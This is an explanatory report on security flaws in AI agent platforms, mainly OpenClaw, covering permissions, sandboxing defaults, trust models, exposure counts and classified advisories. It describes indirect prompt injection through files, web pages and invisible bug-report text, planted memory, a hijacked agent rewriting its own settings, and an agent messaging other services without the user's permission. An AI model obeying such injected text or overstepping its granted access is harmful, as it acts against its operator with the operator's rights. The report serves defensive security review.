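# Security flaws in AI agent platforms: permissions, resource limits and protocols

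## How an agent platform turns a message into an action

An agent platform is installable software that lets a language model act on a machine, while a chatbot only returns text. The platform finds any request in the model's output to run a command, open a file or send a message, and carries it out with the access rights of the person who started the program. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such platforms from developer libraries like LangChain. A programmer who uses a library builds the application around it and decides what the result may access, whereas OpenClaw, Nanobot and PicoClaw arrive complete and run with all the privileges of whoever launches them. Judging from Nous Research's *Agent Loop Internals*, Hermes Agent appears to go through much the same cycle of prompts and tool calls. Paperclip is another such platform.

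OpenClaw is the best known of them. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that it came out in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and took its present name on 29 January. The number of people who run it is harder to establish. Writers mostly cite its GitHub stars, which are bookmarks on a code-hosting site and measure interest more than use. United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* reports 363,000 stars as of April 2026, and 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to the internet in early 2026. The second figure is closer to a count of running copies, but it excludes those that outsiders cannot reach.

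The code also changes quickly. According to the announcement of OpenClaw 2.0, which came out at the end of August 2026, the project had already made 106 releases in 230 days, and roughly half of all the code contributions it had ever merged were part of that one update. An analysis from the spring of 2026 therefore describes a rather different program from the one in the current documentation, even where the broad architecture is the same.

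### From Telegram to the gateway

An agent uses the authority of its operator, the person who installed and configured the platform. Suppose the operator is away from home and sends the agent a Telegram message asking it to tidy the downloads folder on their home computer. Although the request isn't hostile, it passes through a series of components before any file moves, and most of them could stop it.

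A message first reaches the channel adapter, the component that connects the platform to one messaging service. By default, OpenClaw's Telegram adapter repeatedly checks Telegram's servers for new messages, according to OpenClaw's setup guide. Each message arrives with the numeric ID of the sender's account. Telegram has already established who the sender is (authentication), but the adapter must still decide whether that sender may give this agent orders (authorisation).

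OpenClaw's *Telegram access control* sets out four policies for direct messages. The "disabled" policy refuses everyone, and "open" can admit any Telegram user who finds or guesses the bot's name. Under "allowlist", the adapter admits only accounts the operator has listed (an allowlist is a list of permitted senders, commands or addresses, and the system refuses everything else). The default policy is "pairing", under which, according to OpenClaw's security overview, an unknown sender receives a code and can't reach the agent until someone approves it.

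So the adapter needs to identify the sender by something that cannot pass to another person. A Telegram username can. OpenClaw's setup now asks only for numeric IDs, which stay with the account, though older installations may still hold usernames. Suwansathit and colleagues trace the recurring fault across OpenClaw's fifteen adapters to code that used changeable identity fields to decide who had permission. Approving someone for direct messages through pairing gives that person no rights in group chats, but if the installation has no owner yet, the first approved sender also becomes the owner, with access to owner-only commands and to command approvals.

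After accepting the message, the adapter attaches a session key, a label that routes the message to the right conversation, and passes the message to the gateway. The key does not prove who sent the message. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* lists the belief that session keys separate users as a common misreading of the design. OpenClaw is designed for each gateway to serve a single operator or a team whose members trust one another.

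The gateway is the central service that receives messages, authenticates callers and passes work to the agent and its tools. The adapter has already identified the sender of the Telegram message. Other callers, such as a browser page, a command-line program or a phone, connect to the gateway directly over WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a two-way connection open. By default, the gateway listens only on loopback, the network address that programs on the same machine use to reach each other. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes the handshake as it stood before version 2.0. In the usual set-up, the caller presents an access token (a secret string that proves its right to connect) or a password, gives a device identity and signs a random challenge. A new device then needs approval, which the gateway can give automatically to a direct connection from the same machine. Help Net Security's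 *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that, since version 2.0, the guided setup also halts a network installation that would expose OpenClaw without authentication.

Completing the handshake proves only who a caller is. Its scopes, the named sets of permissions attached to a connection or access token, determine what it may do. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* lists a read scope for status, logs and other calls that change nothing, and a write scope for sending messages and invoking tools. Changing the configuration requires the admin scope, which also satisfies every other operator scope. Narrower scopes cover jobs such as answering approval requests. To refuse a request at this point, the gateway needs both the scopes the connection holds and the scope the requested operation requires. Someone must have recorded that required scope correctly for every operation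 the gateway offers.

### Context, model and prompt injection

The gateway now starts a run of the agent. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the steps in order: intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, reply, and saving the record. Runs in the same conversation happen one at a time, so two messages about the same folder do not cause two copies of the agent to move the same files at once.

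Context assembly means building the text that the model will read. The model starts each call with no information about the operator's machine, and freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* points out that the model has no history or tools unless the platform includes them in that text. For the folder request, the text contains OpenClaw's base instructions, standing instruction files, the earlier conversation, the new message, and the instructions of any installed skills. A skill is an add-on, often made by a third party, that is built around a file of directions. Suwansathit and colleagues note that OpenClaw loads skills with operator-level trust.

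At this stage, the platform could leave a piece of text out of the prompt or withhold tools from the agent. To filter text reliably, the code that builds the prompt would have to decide whether the text is safe to place among trusted instructions, which is the question Zhang and colleagues pose for this boundary. The answer depends on what the text means, so a word filter handles it badly. Withholding tools is far easier. If the operator has configured a chat so that the agent cannot write or edit files from it, OpenClaw applies that rule together with its global and per-agent rules, and blocks a tool if any of them denies it.

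The platform then sends the package to the model, which may run at an outside provider or on local hardware. The model returns either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request for the platform to do something. Tidying a folder takes several rounds. The first tool call might list the files. The platform runs it and returns the result to the model, which then issues tool calls to create subfolders and move files into them.

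A model also sometimes declines a request, but OpenClaw's stated order of defence puts identity first, scope next and the model last, on the assumption that somebody will manipulate the model.

The reason for that assumption is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. The operator's request, the file names and the contents of any file the agent opens all reach the model as text, and no marking in that text reliably separates instructions from data. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes the indirect form, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, a document, an email or the output of a tool, and the agent takes them for part of its task. A downloads folder is full of files made by other people, so an agent that opens an unlabelled document to find out where it belongs may read instructions that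 a stranger wrote for it. The adapter's check, though correct, covers only the operator and not the people who wrote the files.

One of OpenClaw's own fixes, in version 2026.4.23, follows this reasoning. The agent had a tool for changing the gateway's settings, and a list of forbidden changes was meant to block the dangerous ones. *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, records that the developers replaced that list with an allowlist. The agent may now change only a few prompt and model settings and the rules for when a mention activates it. Such a check is said to fail closed, because it blocks any setting that nobody thought about. The flaw was still rated high severity, although only the owner could reach the vulnerable tool. The project explained that the model is not a "trusted principal", so what a manipulated model does in an owner's session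 does not count as the owner's action.

### Command policy, execution and reply

In the folder example, the model has asked to move some files. The agent runtime, the part of the platform that handles tool calls, checks that request against a schema, which describes the form each argument must take. This check can establish that a path is text, but not that it lies inside the downloads folder. Plug-ins can also inspect the call at this point and block it. Some tools then run inside the platform's process, while a command for the operator's machine goes to a component on that machine that applies the command policy.

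OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes five modes for that policy:

- **deny** blocks every command on the host;
- **allowlist** runs listed commands and blocks the rest;
- **ask** runs listed commands and puts the rest to a human;
- **auto** runs listed commands and sends eligible others to a reviewer, usually a second model call, which may allow one execution, refuse with a reason or pass the question to a human;
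- **full** runs commands without the ordinary prompts.

The command policy defaults to `full` on the operator's own machine. OpenClaw calls this an intentional choice for a trusted single operator, and it does make the assistant more pleasant to use. But unless the operator changes the default, the policy will not stop the folder request or any other command that the model can be led to issue.

An operator who picks a stricter mode has to consider what it checks. An allowlist compares the program, and optionally its arguments, with saved entries. If an entry names only the system's file-moving program, the agent can move any file that program can reach, to any location. OpenClaw lets the operator add a pattern for the arguments, and any rule about a particular folder would have to go there.

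An approval is a recorded human decision that a particular action may go ahead. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* explains that the prompt can let a person run this exact request once, allow it permanently, or refuse it. Minutes can pass before the person answers, and if the command or the script it runs can change in that time, the machine may run something the person didn't approve. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. OpenClaw guards against it by tying the approval to the working directory, the full arguments and the program's location, and by refusing to run the command if any of these change. For scripts, it also tries to tie the approval to the file, but it describes this protection as best-effort and doesn't create an approval when it can't identify exactly one file. If a prompt is necessary and nobody can be reached, the action is refused by default.

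The auto mode again relies on a model to judge commands. This reviewer receives the command, its arguments, the directory, the names of environment variables and some analysis of the command's structure. Any of these may contain text from an attacker, so OpenClaw instructs the reviewer to treat them as untrusted data and hands the decision to a human if the text contains instructions aimed at the reviewer. This should catch clumsy attempts but probably cannot catch all attempts, since it relies on the model detecting the manipulation.

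The command then runs either directly on the host or in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. According to OpenClaw's documentation, sandboxing is off by default, and when an operator turns it on, it uses Docker, a common tool for running programs in isolated containers, unless they choose another option. A command running directly on the host can read and change whatever the operator's account can, while a sandboxed command can reach only what the operator has made available. For this request, that would be the downloads folder and perhaps nothing else.

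Unlike the earlier checks, a sandbox works regardless of who asked, why, or whether the command looks suspicious. A command can't read the password file because the file isn't in the sandbox. But somebody has to configure the sandbox well. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw did not enforce isolation itself and that the strength of the container depended on its settings, so a sandbox with the whole home directory attached would protect very little.

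The result goes back to the model, which composes a reply, and the adapter delivers it to Telegram. A plug-in can cancel an outgoing message, but it would first need to recognise that the message contains something private or is going to the wrong person. The platform also saves the exchange and includes it as context in later runs. Wang and colleagues describe how planted text can stay in an agent's memory and keep influencing its behaviour after the original source is gone.

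Under the default settings, the main safeguard between a message and an action is the check on the sender. This is a reasonable defence against strangers who write to the bot, but it doesn't protect against a stranger's text that arrives inside a file.

### Why a missing check costs more on an agent platform

Most of the faults would be familiar to web developers. Zhang and colleagues list a parser that executes part of its input as code, a loader that unpacks data from a marketplace without inspecting it, and a permission check that runs after the action it was meant to control. In a photo gallery or a calculator, such a bug might delete some photos or give a wrong sum. It can do more harm in an agent platform, which has access to the user's shell (the program through which a person gives an operating system commands), files and stored credentials. Every stage of the pipeline runs with the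 same rights, so nothing inside the platform limits the damage from a mistake in one stage.

A platform can also be unsafe even when each of its components is sound. Zhang and colleagues describe a harmless skill whose setup code runs before the permission check, and a secure sandbox that the dispatcher bypasses by resolving a path outside it. The skill and the sandbox would each pass a review, because the fault is in the code that connects them to the rest of the platform.

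Prompt injection makes this worse by letting more people exploit a bug. A bug in how a desktop program handles file paths may matter little if only the user types the paths. On an agent platform, the model supplies the paths, and text on the web pages it reads can influence its choice. Even so, OpenClaw does not count an injection alone as a vulnerability in the platform; a report has to show that the injected text got past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. This rule arguably understates the risk to users, who lose their files either way, but it is workable for code reviewers because it points to a check that a developer can add.

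According to OpenClaw, most failures happen simply because someone messaged the bot and it did what they asked. An operator who leaves the bot open to everyone with full command rights has a worse problem than any parser bug. But configuration protects the operator only if the code enforces it, and in a fair share of the published flaws, it did not.

### Three families of flaw, and the notices that record them

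The largest family of flaws is **wrong permission decisions**, in which the platform allows a person or the model to do something its rules forbid. In March 2026, OpenClaw disclosed that a chat command for editing its allowlists did not check for the admin scope, so a caller with only the write scope could change who was allowed to message the agent. The platform authenticated the caller and had defined the scopes and the rule clearly enough, but this one route lacked the line of code that should have checked the caller's scope against the rule.

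**Unlimited use of resources** is a different sort of failure because each action may be permitted. The platform accepts an attachment of any size and loads it into memory, or lets the agent call the model repeatedly while the operator pays for every token, the unit of text providers use to measure and bill usage. Zhang and colleagues left general resource exhaustion out of their categories because it appears only when a program runs, and their method reads source code. They kept the cases where the fix had added something visible in the code, such as a size limit. Their results therefore cover this family less fully than permissions.

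**Faulty protocol implementations** arise where two programs communicate. A protocol is the set of rules both sides follow. Examples are WebSocket and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An implementation can skip a step the rules require, or trust a field that the other side can fill with anything. Wang and colleagues relay a finding by the company Oasis Security that a malicious web page could hijack an OpenClaw agent on the visitor's own computer, with no browser plug-in and no action beyond ordinary browsing. Listening only on loopback, the address a computer uses to connect to itself, blocks other machines but not a browser on the same computer. Such a hijacking also involves a wrong permission decision, so one flaw can belong to more than one family.

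Developers disclose flaws like these in security advisories, notices that give the flaw, its severity and the versions affected. OpenClaw has hundreds of them. For example, GitLab Advisory Database's *Mutating internal /allowlist chat commands missed operator.admin scope enforcement* (2026), the advisory on the allowlist command, names version 2026.3.24 as the fix and labels the flaw CWE-862. That label is the entry for "Missing Authorization" in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of weakness. Many unrelated flaws share a CWE number because it gives the type of mistake.

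The severity rating comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines several judgements about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. This flaw is judged to allow a simple attack over the network that requires some existing privileges but no action by a user. The attack is also judged to seriously harm the integrity of data, but not its confidentiality or availability. Under CVSS version 3.1, these judgements give a score of 6.5, or medium.

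A CVE number, by contrast, identifies one particular flaw, so different databases can refer to the same one. OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026) appears to describe the same allowlist flaw, with the same command, missing scope and fixed version. Its severity score is 7.1, or high. The judgements behind the two scores are almost identical, but OSV's record uses version 4.0 of the scoring formula. An operator who installs only fixes marked "high" would install this one if they relied on OSV and skip it if they relied on the other database.

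## Deciding whom the platform trusts

A behaviour is a security flaw only if it breaks a promise about who may do what, so a review has to start with those promises. Letting people run whatever code they like, for example, can be the purpose of a product. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a hosted service where customers designed agents and ran their own Python code. The team, from IBM Research, did not consider a customer's ability to build a malicious agent a flaw. It did object that the code could reach internal certificates and files from earlier runs from inside its container, so one customer might read what another had left behind. The hosting company owed its customers protection from one another, whereas leftover files on a single-user laptop break no such promise.

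OpenClaw's maintainers sort incoming reports in the same way. Under OpenClaw's security policy, a report about a plug-in, like one about prompt injection, must show that something got past a boundary. A plug-in that loaded without authentication would count. Showing that a plug-in reads files or runs commands isn't enough, because an operator who installs a plug-in gives it the same trust as any other program on the machine. The maintainers accepted the report about the agent's tool for changing the gateway's settings because they had promised a boundary there between the model and the operator, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*.

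### One operator, or a team that trusts itself

In May 2026, OpenClaw's trust model described a personal assistant with one user per gateway, though it also accepted a business agent shared by a single company team. By July, the description had widened to "a team whose members trust each other", with group chats and multi-user operation listed as supported within such a team. A reviewer therefore needs the version of the trust model that matches the code under review.

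Besides the people who chat with the agent, the platform trusts the computer's administrators, anyone who can change the files in its settings directory, and every caller that authenticates to the gateway. It also trusts nodes, which are other devices, such as a Mac, that the operator has paired with the gateway so that the agent can act on them. After pairing, whatever the gateway does on a node counts as the operator's own action.

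Trusting local files can expose a user's data to anyone who gains access to the computer. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a seller on a forum for stolen data asked $25,000 for access to a British chief executive's computer, and the selling point was the executive's OpenClaw assistant. The assistant had kept its records, including conversations and personal details, in unencrypted text files. A buyer could read them without exploiting a flaw in OpenClaw, because its design relies on the operating system to keep strangers away from the disk.

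Sharing an agent gives more people the operator's power. OpenClaw's maintainers state that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the agent's authority to use them. If a company lets all its staff message a Slack bot, any of them can get the agent to open files or run commands that its policy allows. Separate conversations give the staff some privacy from one another but not separate permissions.

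By default, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can list, read and search the sessions of every other agent on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. Putting an agent in a sandbox limits what that agent can read, but unsandboxed agents can still read its transcripts. An operator can narrow this access, but for people who don't trust one another, the maintainers recommend separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. According to the May documentation, a team that shares one agent should run it on a dedicated machine under a dedicated account, with no personal accounts or password managers signed in.

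Restricting who can command an agent in a group chat does not restrict whose messages it reads. When an approved member replies to somebody else's message, the platform may add the quoted text and the earlier thread to the prompt. In May 2026, the platform kept all of this text by default, whoever wrote it, but had a separate setting to filter it by sender. If a report shows only that such text reaches the prompt, the maintainers treat it as a suggestion for hardening.

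Connecting the gateway to the internet lets strangers send it requests without going through Telegram or Slack. The operator then depends heavily on the gateway's authentication. According to CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report*, this authentication historically treated local network access as proof of identity. OpenClaw's security policy puts public internet exposure out of scope, along with "using OpenClaw in ways that the docs recommend not to".

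### The dispute over what counts as a flaw

That last exclusion is broad, but the maintainers have reasons to exclude some reports. Some of the reports they close concern Discord code that does not exist in the project. Others concern a missing header that would require browsers to use encrypted connections, on a gateway reachable only from its own machine.

A default setting lets the gateway approve some new nodes automatically. Before approving a node, the gateway connects to the device over SSH, an encrypted remote-login protocol, and checks that the device's key exactly matches the pending request. The key must already be under the operator's account on a machine the operator controls. An outsider who could meet that condition would already have most of what the approval grants.

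The maintainers' position is harder to defend where the product encourages sharing. Version 2.0 introduced shared cloud sessions, in which several people work with one agent, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in The Register. After that release, OpenClaw's documentation described the roles an operator can give to teammates as "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation". The disclaimer is candid, but it helps only the operators who read it. As invitations become easier to send, operators will more often invite people they would never let use their own computer.

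Critics base their argument on how people use the platform. CertiK holds that OpenClaw's original design assumed a trusted local environment and that real deployments soon outgrew it. It considers misconfiguration at least as great a risk as bugs in the code. One of its examples is a disabled sandbox. OpenClaw disables the sandbox by default, so an operator can have this problem without changing any settings. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) likewise contrasts a local, personal design with installations that are on the internet and have several users.

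Users' complaints support this. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorts the weaknesses described in reports about OpenClaw, and access problems are the largest group, at 35.3%. One user had connected the agent to Discord and Telegram and found it sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. OpenClaw's *Security* states that an agent with the messaging tool can, by default, send across conversations and services. At least the Discord messages may therefore not have broken any promise OpenClaw made, although the user evidently thought they had.

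The maintainers' rule works well for deciding whether the code has a bug. Most critics are asking whether the installations people run are safe, and closing a report does not settle that. For an operator, the answer depends on whether the trust model allows for everyone who can reach the agent, directly or through text it reads.

### Bugs, oversights and the risk of acting as the user

Eykholt and colleagues also examined OpenClaw's code as of February 2026 and distinguished two problems that an update can fix from one that it cannot. They class CVE-2026-25253, which let an attacker take over an installation after a single click, as a temporary implementation bug, and a container-leakage fault that could deny service as a design oversight. They consider the third problem, that a manipulated agent might rewrite its own settings or code, inherent in an agent that acts as its user. The agent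 can reach its own program files because it has the user's rights and its main session is not sandboxed by default.

Each kind of problem needs a different remedy. A patch can supply a missing check, and a redesign can correct an oversight. The inherent risk shrinks only when the agent has fewer rights, for instance in a sandbox or under a separate account. The fix to the settings tool stops the model from making dangerous changes through that tool, but an agent that may run any command as the operator can probably still reach the settings file another way.

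Eykholt and colleagues at IBM tested a proprietary coding assistant whose developers had misjudged whom to trust. The assistant worked on bug reports in a code repository once the repository's owner had tagged them, and its developers held that tagging a report meant consenting to everything the agent then did. But people with no right to change the code could write those reports, and they could include text that was invisible on the displayed page but still reached the model. The owner could therefore approve instructions without ever seeing them. The team recommends treating such text as untrusted and limiting each tool according to the user, the repository and the task.

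Even a sound trust decision is hard to express in OpenClaw's settings. Its allowlists apply at several levels (global, agent, session and tool), and the rules about which one prevails are complicated. Eykholt and colleagues warn that such policies are difficult to understand, and that users may weaken the protections or make mistakes that an audit misses. OpenClaw's built-in audit command catches some conflicts, such as a strict global tool profile that an individual agent's profile overrides. It also warns about blocking rules written to match a command's text, because the platform compares only the command's name. No audit can detect that an operator who meant to admit one colleague has admitted the whole department, because the settings are valid.

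### How many installations are exposed

CertiK, using data up to 18 March 2026, reports more than 135,000 instances on the internet, in 82 countries. The count almost certainly comes from the security-rating company SecurityScorecard, since Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, reported the same total on 12 February in connection with that company's research. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) gives two figures that total about 245,000. Li and colleagues give over 500,000, from a search that a Cato Networks researcher ran during an interview with VentureBeat.

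Other scans help put these totals in context. Censys, which runs a search engine for internet-connected machines, published *OpenClaw in the Wild*, and Cruz, at the security firm Bitsight, published *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* covers the early stage of that company's count. CyberDesserts (2026) searched Censys again at the end of March and reported the results in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*.

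| Date in 2026 | Source | Count | What "exposed" meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | The title of the control page was visible from the internet |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | over 30,000 | A distinct instance answered a daily probe of the default port at least once |
| February | SecurityScorecard | over 40,000 in the first day, later over 135,000 | The company's own scans recognised OpenClaw from its responses |
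| 24 March | VentureBeat | almost 500,000 | A live Censys search returned the instance; the query is not public |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Censys had recently identified OpenClaw on one of four ports |
| May | Cyera | about 65,000 and about 180,000 | The search engines Shodan and ZoomEye, respectively, listed a public server |

The two March figures come from the same search engine, one week apart, and one is almost eight times the other. CyberDesserts published its query, which covers only OpenClaw's default port and three nearby ones, so it would miss an installation behind an ordinary web address. The larger search may have included such installations, or it may have counted old records and duplicates, but nobody can tell without its query. The CyberDesserts count deserves more weight because others can repeat it.

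The trend is also unclear. CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53% between February and the end of March, while the Cato researcher told VentureBeat that it had almost doubled in a week. CyberDesserts compared one company's scans with another's, so part of the reported fall may be due to a difference in method.

Cyera's figures cannot be added together to get a number of servers either. VPN Central's *OpenClaw Chain Vulnerabilities Expose Public AI Agent Servers to Attack* warns that more than one search engine can list the same machine. An instance is also different from a machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard's early count of 40,214 instances came from 28,663 internet addresses.

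Attackers cannot necessarily use a gateway just because it is visible. Censys found that most of the instances it could see required an access token. SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% of the deployments it observed as vulnerable. Infosecurity Magazine, also reporting on that company's research, put the share at 63%, so the proportion evidently depended on when and how the company measured it. Li and colleagues list 15,000 directly exploitable instances beside their total of 500,000, but VentureBeat's table attributes the two numbers to different organisations, so the rate of about 3% that they imply means little.

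A token may not be much protection, however. Cruz found that the gateway accepted a single letter as a valid token, and that versions released before the project was named OpenClaw could run without authentication. An installation that disappears from the scans may still be as risky as before in other respects because, as CyberDesserts points out, closing the port doesn't change the agent's permissions or what else is on the machine.

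### The current defaults

As of October 2026, OpenClaw's gateway listens only on loopback in an ordinary installation. ClawBeat's *I Gave OpenClaw Access to My Mac* (2026), a machine-written summary of a hands-on test, reports this setting for version 2026.9.3. Container images are a documented exception. They listen on an address that other machines can reach, and OpenClaw tells operators to require authentication when using them. Pairing is the default for direct messages on most chat services, and group access requires an allowlist. On a few workspace services, OpenClaw instead trusts every workspace member.

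Sandboxing is off by default, according to OpenClaw's security policy, and ClawBeat's summary of the Register article reports that version 2.0 also shipped with its sandbox for untrusted code disabled. A reviewer could easily misread the setting that chooses where commands run. Its default value was once "sandbox", yet commands still ran directly on the machine unless the operator had separately turned sandboxing on. The default later became "auto", which uses a sandbox if one is available and the gateway's machine if not. Even with sandboxing on, only the tools move into the isolated environment, while the gateway stays outside it, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*.

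According to OpenClaw's September 2026 documentation, commands on the operator's machine still needed no approval by default, and the tester of version 2026.9.3 saw the label "Default (Full Access)". A related default appears to have become stricter. In May, if an approval prompt could not reach anyone, OpenClaw's listed fallback was "full", which allowed the command. By July, it was "deny". The fallback matters only to operators who have turned prompts on, but for them it is worth checking on older versions.

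### Five questions for the code

Once the trusted parties and the settings are written down, a reviewer can check whether the code behaves as documented. Zhang and colleagues examined the points where user input enters the agent, where the agent hands work to its tools, and where it contacts the outside network. At each point they asked what data an attacker could control, what privileged operation followed, and which component came between the two. From this they derived five yes-or-no questions, which also organise the rules of their code scanner, ClawAudit. To classify a flaw, a reviewer takes the questions in order and stops at the first one whose check is missing.

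1. Is this text safe to place among trusted instructions? The places to look are the code that builds the prompt and the code that writes to the agent's memory. The trust model has to settle whose text counts as an instruction.
2. Is this value safe to pass to whatever will execute it? This applies wherever the platform starts a command, evaluates code or loads a skill.
3. Does this action stay within its sandbox, file path and size limit? Besides file operations, this covers memory that the platform sets aside for incoming data, and the network address on which it listens.
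4. Is this web address, log line or error message safe to send out? An outgoing request may go somewhere an attacker chose, and a log or an error message may contain a password.
5. Is this caller allowed to use this function? The check belongs at every entry point that accepts a request, including the one that installs skills, and a valid login is not enough to pass it.

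## Reading the public record of flaws

Before reading the code, a reviewer can look up the flaws others have already found in it. OpenClaw has published so many advisories that several research teams have sorted and counted them. The categories help a reviewer decide where to look first, and they are much more informative than the totals, which people quote far more often.

### One advisory at a time

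For an operator, the most useful parts of an advisory are usually the affected versions and the conditions an attack needs. GitLab's list for the OpenClaw package includes flaws in optional plug-ins for Twitch, Matrix and voice calls, which don't affect operators who never installed them. One entry concerns a script for the project's maintainers. Several others work only if the attacker has already logged in to the gateway, and on a gateway that serves one person, such an attacker has probably stolen the operator's token. The first flaw in Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026050124* (2026), a bulletin of 1 May, affects only operators who added one specific program to the list of commands that OpenClaw treats as safe.

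Before looking at the severity score, a sensible reader therefore checks whether the installation includes the component, whether the running version predates the fix and whether the flaw's conditions hold. A high-severity flaw in an unused plug-in can wait, but a medium-severity flaw in code that handles every connection to the gateway probably needs a prompt fix. Some conditions sound rarer than they are. One of GitLab's entries applies only when the gateway is behind a reverse proxy (a server that relays outside traffic to it), which is a common way to reach a home machine from elsewhere.

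### Which components have the most flaws

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University classified the 470 advisories that OpenClaw accumulated between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They sorted them by the interface through which an attacker reaches the system and by the stage of the attack. The ten interfaces range from the channel adapters to the messages agents send one another. Five of the six stages (getting in, running code, stealing credentials, gaining privileges and doing the final damage) come from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. The team added the sixth, "context manipulation", which includes prompt injection. A chart shows which interfaces an attacker could use at each stage, but the study totals advisories only by interface.

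| Interface | February set (190) | Full set (470) |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Channel adapters | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Command policy | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Tool dispatch, where the model's decisions become actions | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
| Sandbox | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Plug-ins and skills | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
| Text the model reads | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) |
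| Operating system, model provider and messages between agents | 0 | 6 (1.3%) |

The gateway and the channel adapters account for just over half of all the advisories in the full set. The gateway has the largest number of serious flaws, with 7 critical and 47 high. But the sandbox has a similar proportion, with 41% of its advisories rated critical or high, compared with 45% for the gateway.

Channel adapters account for a large share of the advisories partly because there are many of them. Each had its own code for checking senders, and 13 of the 35 channel advisories in the February set come from the same mistake, trusting names that a sender can change. Similarly, the team traces three separately reported bypasses of the command policy to the single assumption that the text of a command is enough to show what it will run.

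Anyone who quotes the study should check which set of advisories a number comes from. The overview uses all 470, but the detailed chapters still use many figures from February. The count is 35 in the chapter on channel adapters and 57 in the one on tool dispatch, which adds together February's tool-dispatch and sandbox flaws. Dividing the 35 by 470 would suggest that adapters account for 7% of the record, when the correct share is 25%.

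The 470 came in three waves: 73 from a coordinated audit by 16 February, 150 more by the end of that month, and 247 between the start of March and 15 April. The February set of 190 must therefore include much of the second wave, although the study's table labels the whole set the initial coordinated audit.

### What kinds of mistake they are

A count by component doesn't show what the developers got wrong. The best source for that is OpenClawBench, a collection of advisories that Zhang and colleagues built to test their code scanner. They started with all 602 advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May, then dropped 130 because they couldn't find the fix and 26 because the fix touched no code that the scanner could read, which left 446. The selection is hard to retrace because an appendix gives only 365 advisories with a link to the fix in the OSV database, without explaining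 where the rest of the 446 came from.

The most common label by far is incorrect authorisation (CWE-863), with 77 advisories. In these cases the platform checks permission but gets the answer wrong. Path traversal, which lets someone reach a file outside the permitted folder, has 31, and command injection has 30. The paper also lists 17 cases of resource exhaustion and 18 of "missing authorization", but those 18 carry CWE-285, a broader label for faulty authorisation. CWE-862, the catalogue's entry for a missing check, has another 10. Permission flaws are therefore spread across several labels. The eight that most plainly concern access, authentication or authorisation total 157, or 35% of the benchmark, although this may count advisories with two labels twice.

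Access problems make up almost the same share of users' complaints as they do in OpenClawBench. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, assigned 521 weakness labels to reports about OpenClaw, and 184 of the labels (35.3%) concerned access. The next most common were exposure of sensitive data (96), injection (87) and unsafe execution (61). The match is partly luck, because the two studies counted very different things.

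Akhond and colleagues at York University in Canada collected more than 25,000 posts, dated January to July 2026, from 13 Reddit forums and 358 security-labeled issues from OpenClaw's GitHub repository. Two language models filtered the Reddit posts, using a prompt the team had tuned on 20 examples to miss as little as possible. Both models flagged 1,218 posts. After manual review, the team kept 162 of these and 180 of the GitHub issues. Two people judged each item independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed exactly on 96.6% of the material the study kept.

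To test the filter, the team also read 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none relevant. But a sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate of about 1.5%. The filter discarded more than 20,000 posts, so it could have lost 300 or more relevant ones, roughly twice as many as the study kept. The researchers describe their counts as lower bounds.

The labelling also gives Reddit more weight than GitHub. A Reddit post received two labels on average and a GitHub issue just over one, so 63% of the labels come from Reddit. One post about a badly configured home installation received five. The 35.3% is a share of labels, not flaws, so a long, worried post counts for more than a precise bug report. The team didn't test whether an attacker could exploit any of the weaknesses.

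Even so, the agreement is somewhat informative. Permission problems lead both lists, although Zhang and colleagues began with code that the developers had fixed and most of Akhond and colleagues' labels describe what went wrong for users. The Reddit commenters evidently shared the concern about permissions. Of the 543 usable pieces of advice the team extracted from their replies, the largest group (27%) was about giving the agent less access.

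### Why the totals disagree

Published totals of security flaws in OpenClaw range from about 100 to more than 600, mostly because they were counted on different dates and in different units. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) reported the number of advisories on the project's own page on 10 March. CertiK counted both advisories and CVE numbers a week later. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked*, a hostile blog post, took its total from a public tracker of CVE records. The most recent figure comes from stack.watch, which draws on the US National Vulnerability Database.

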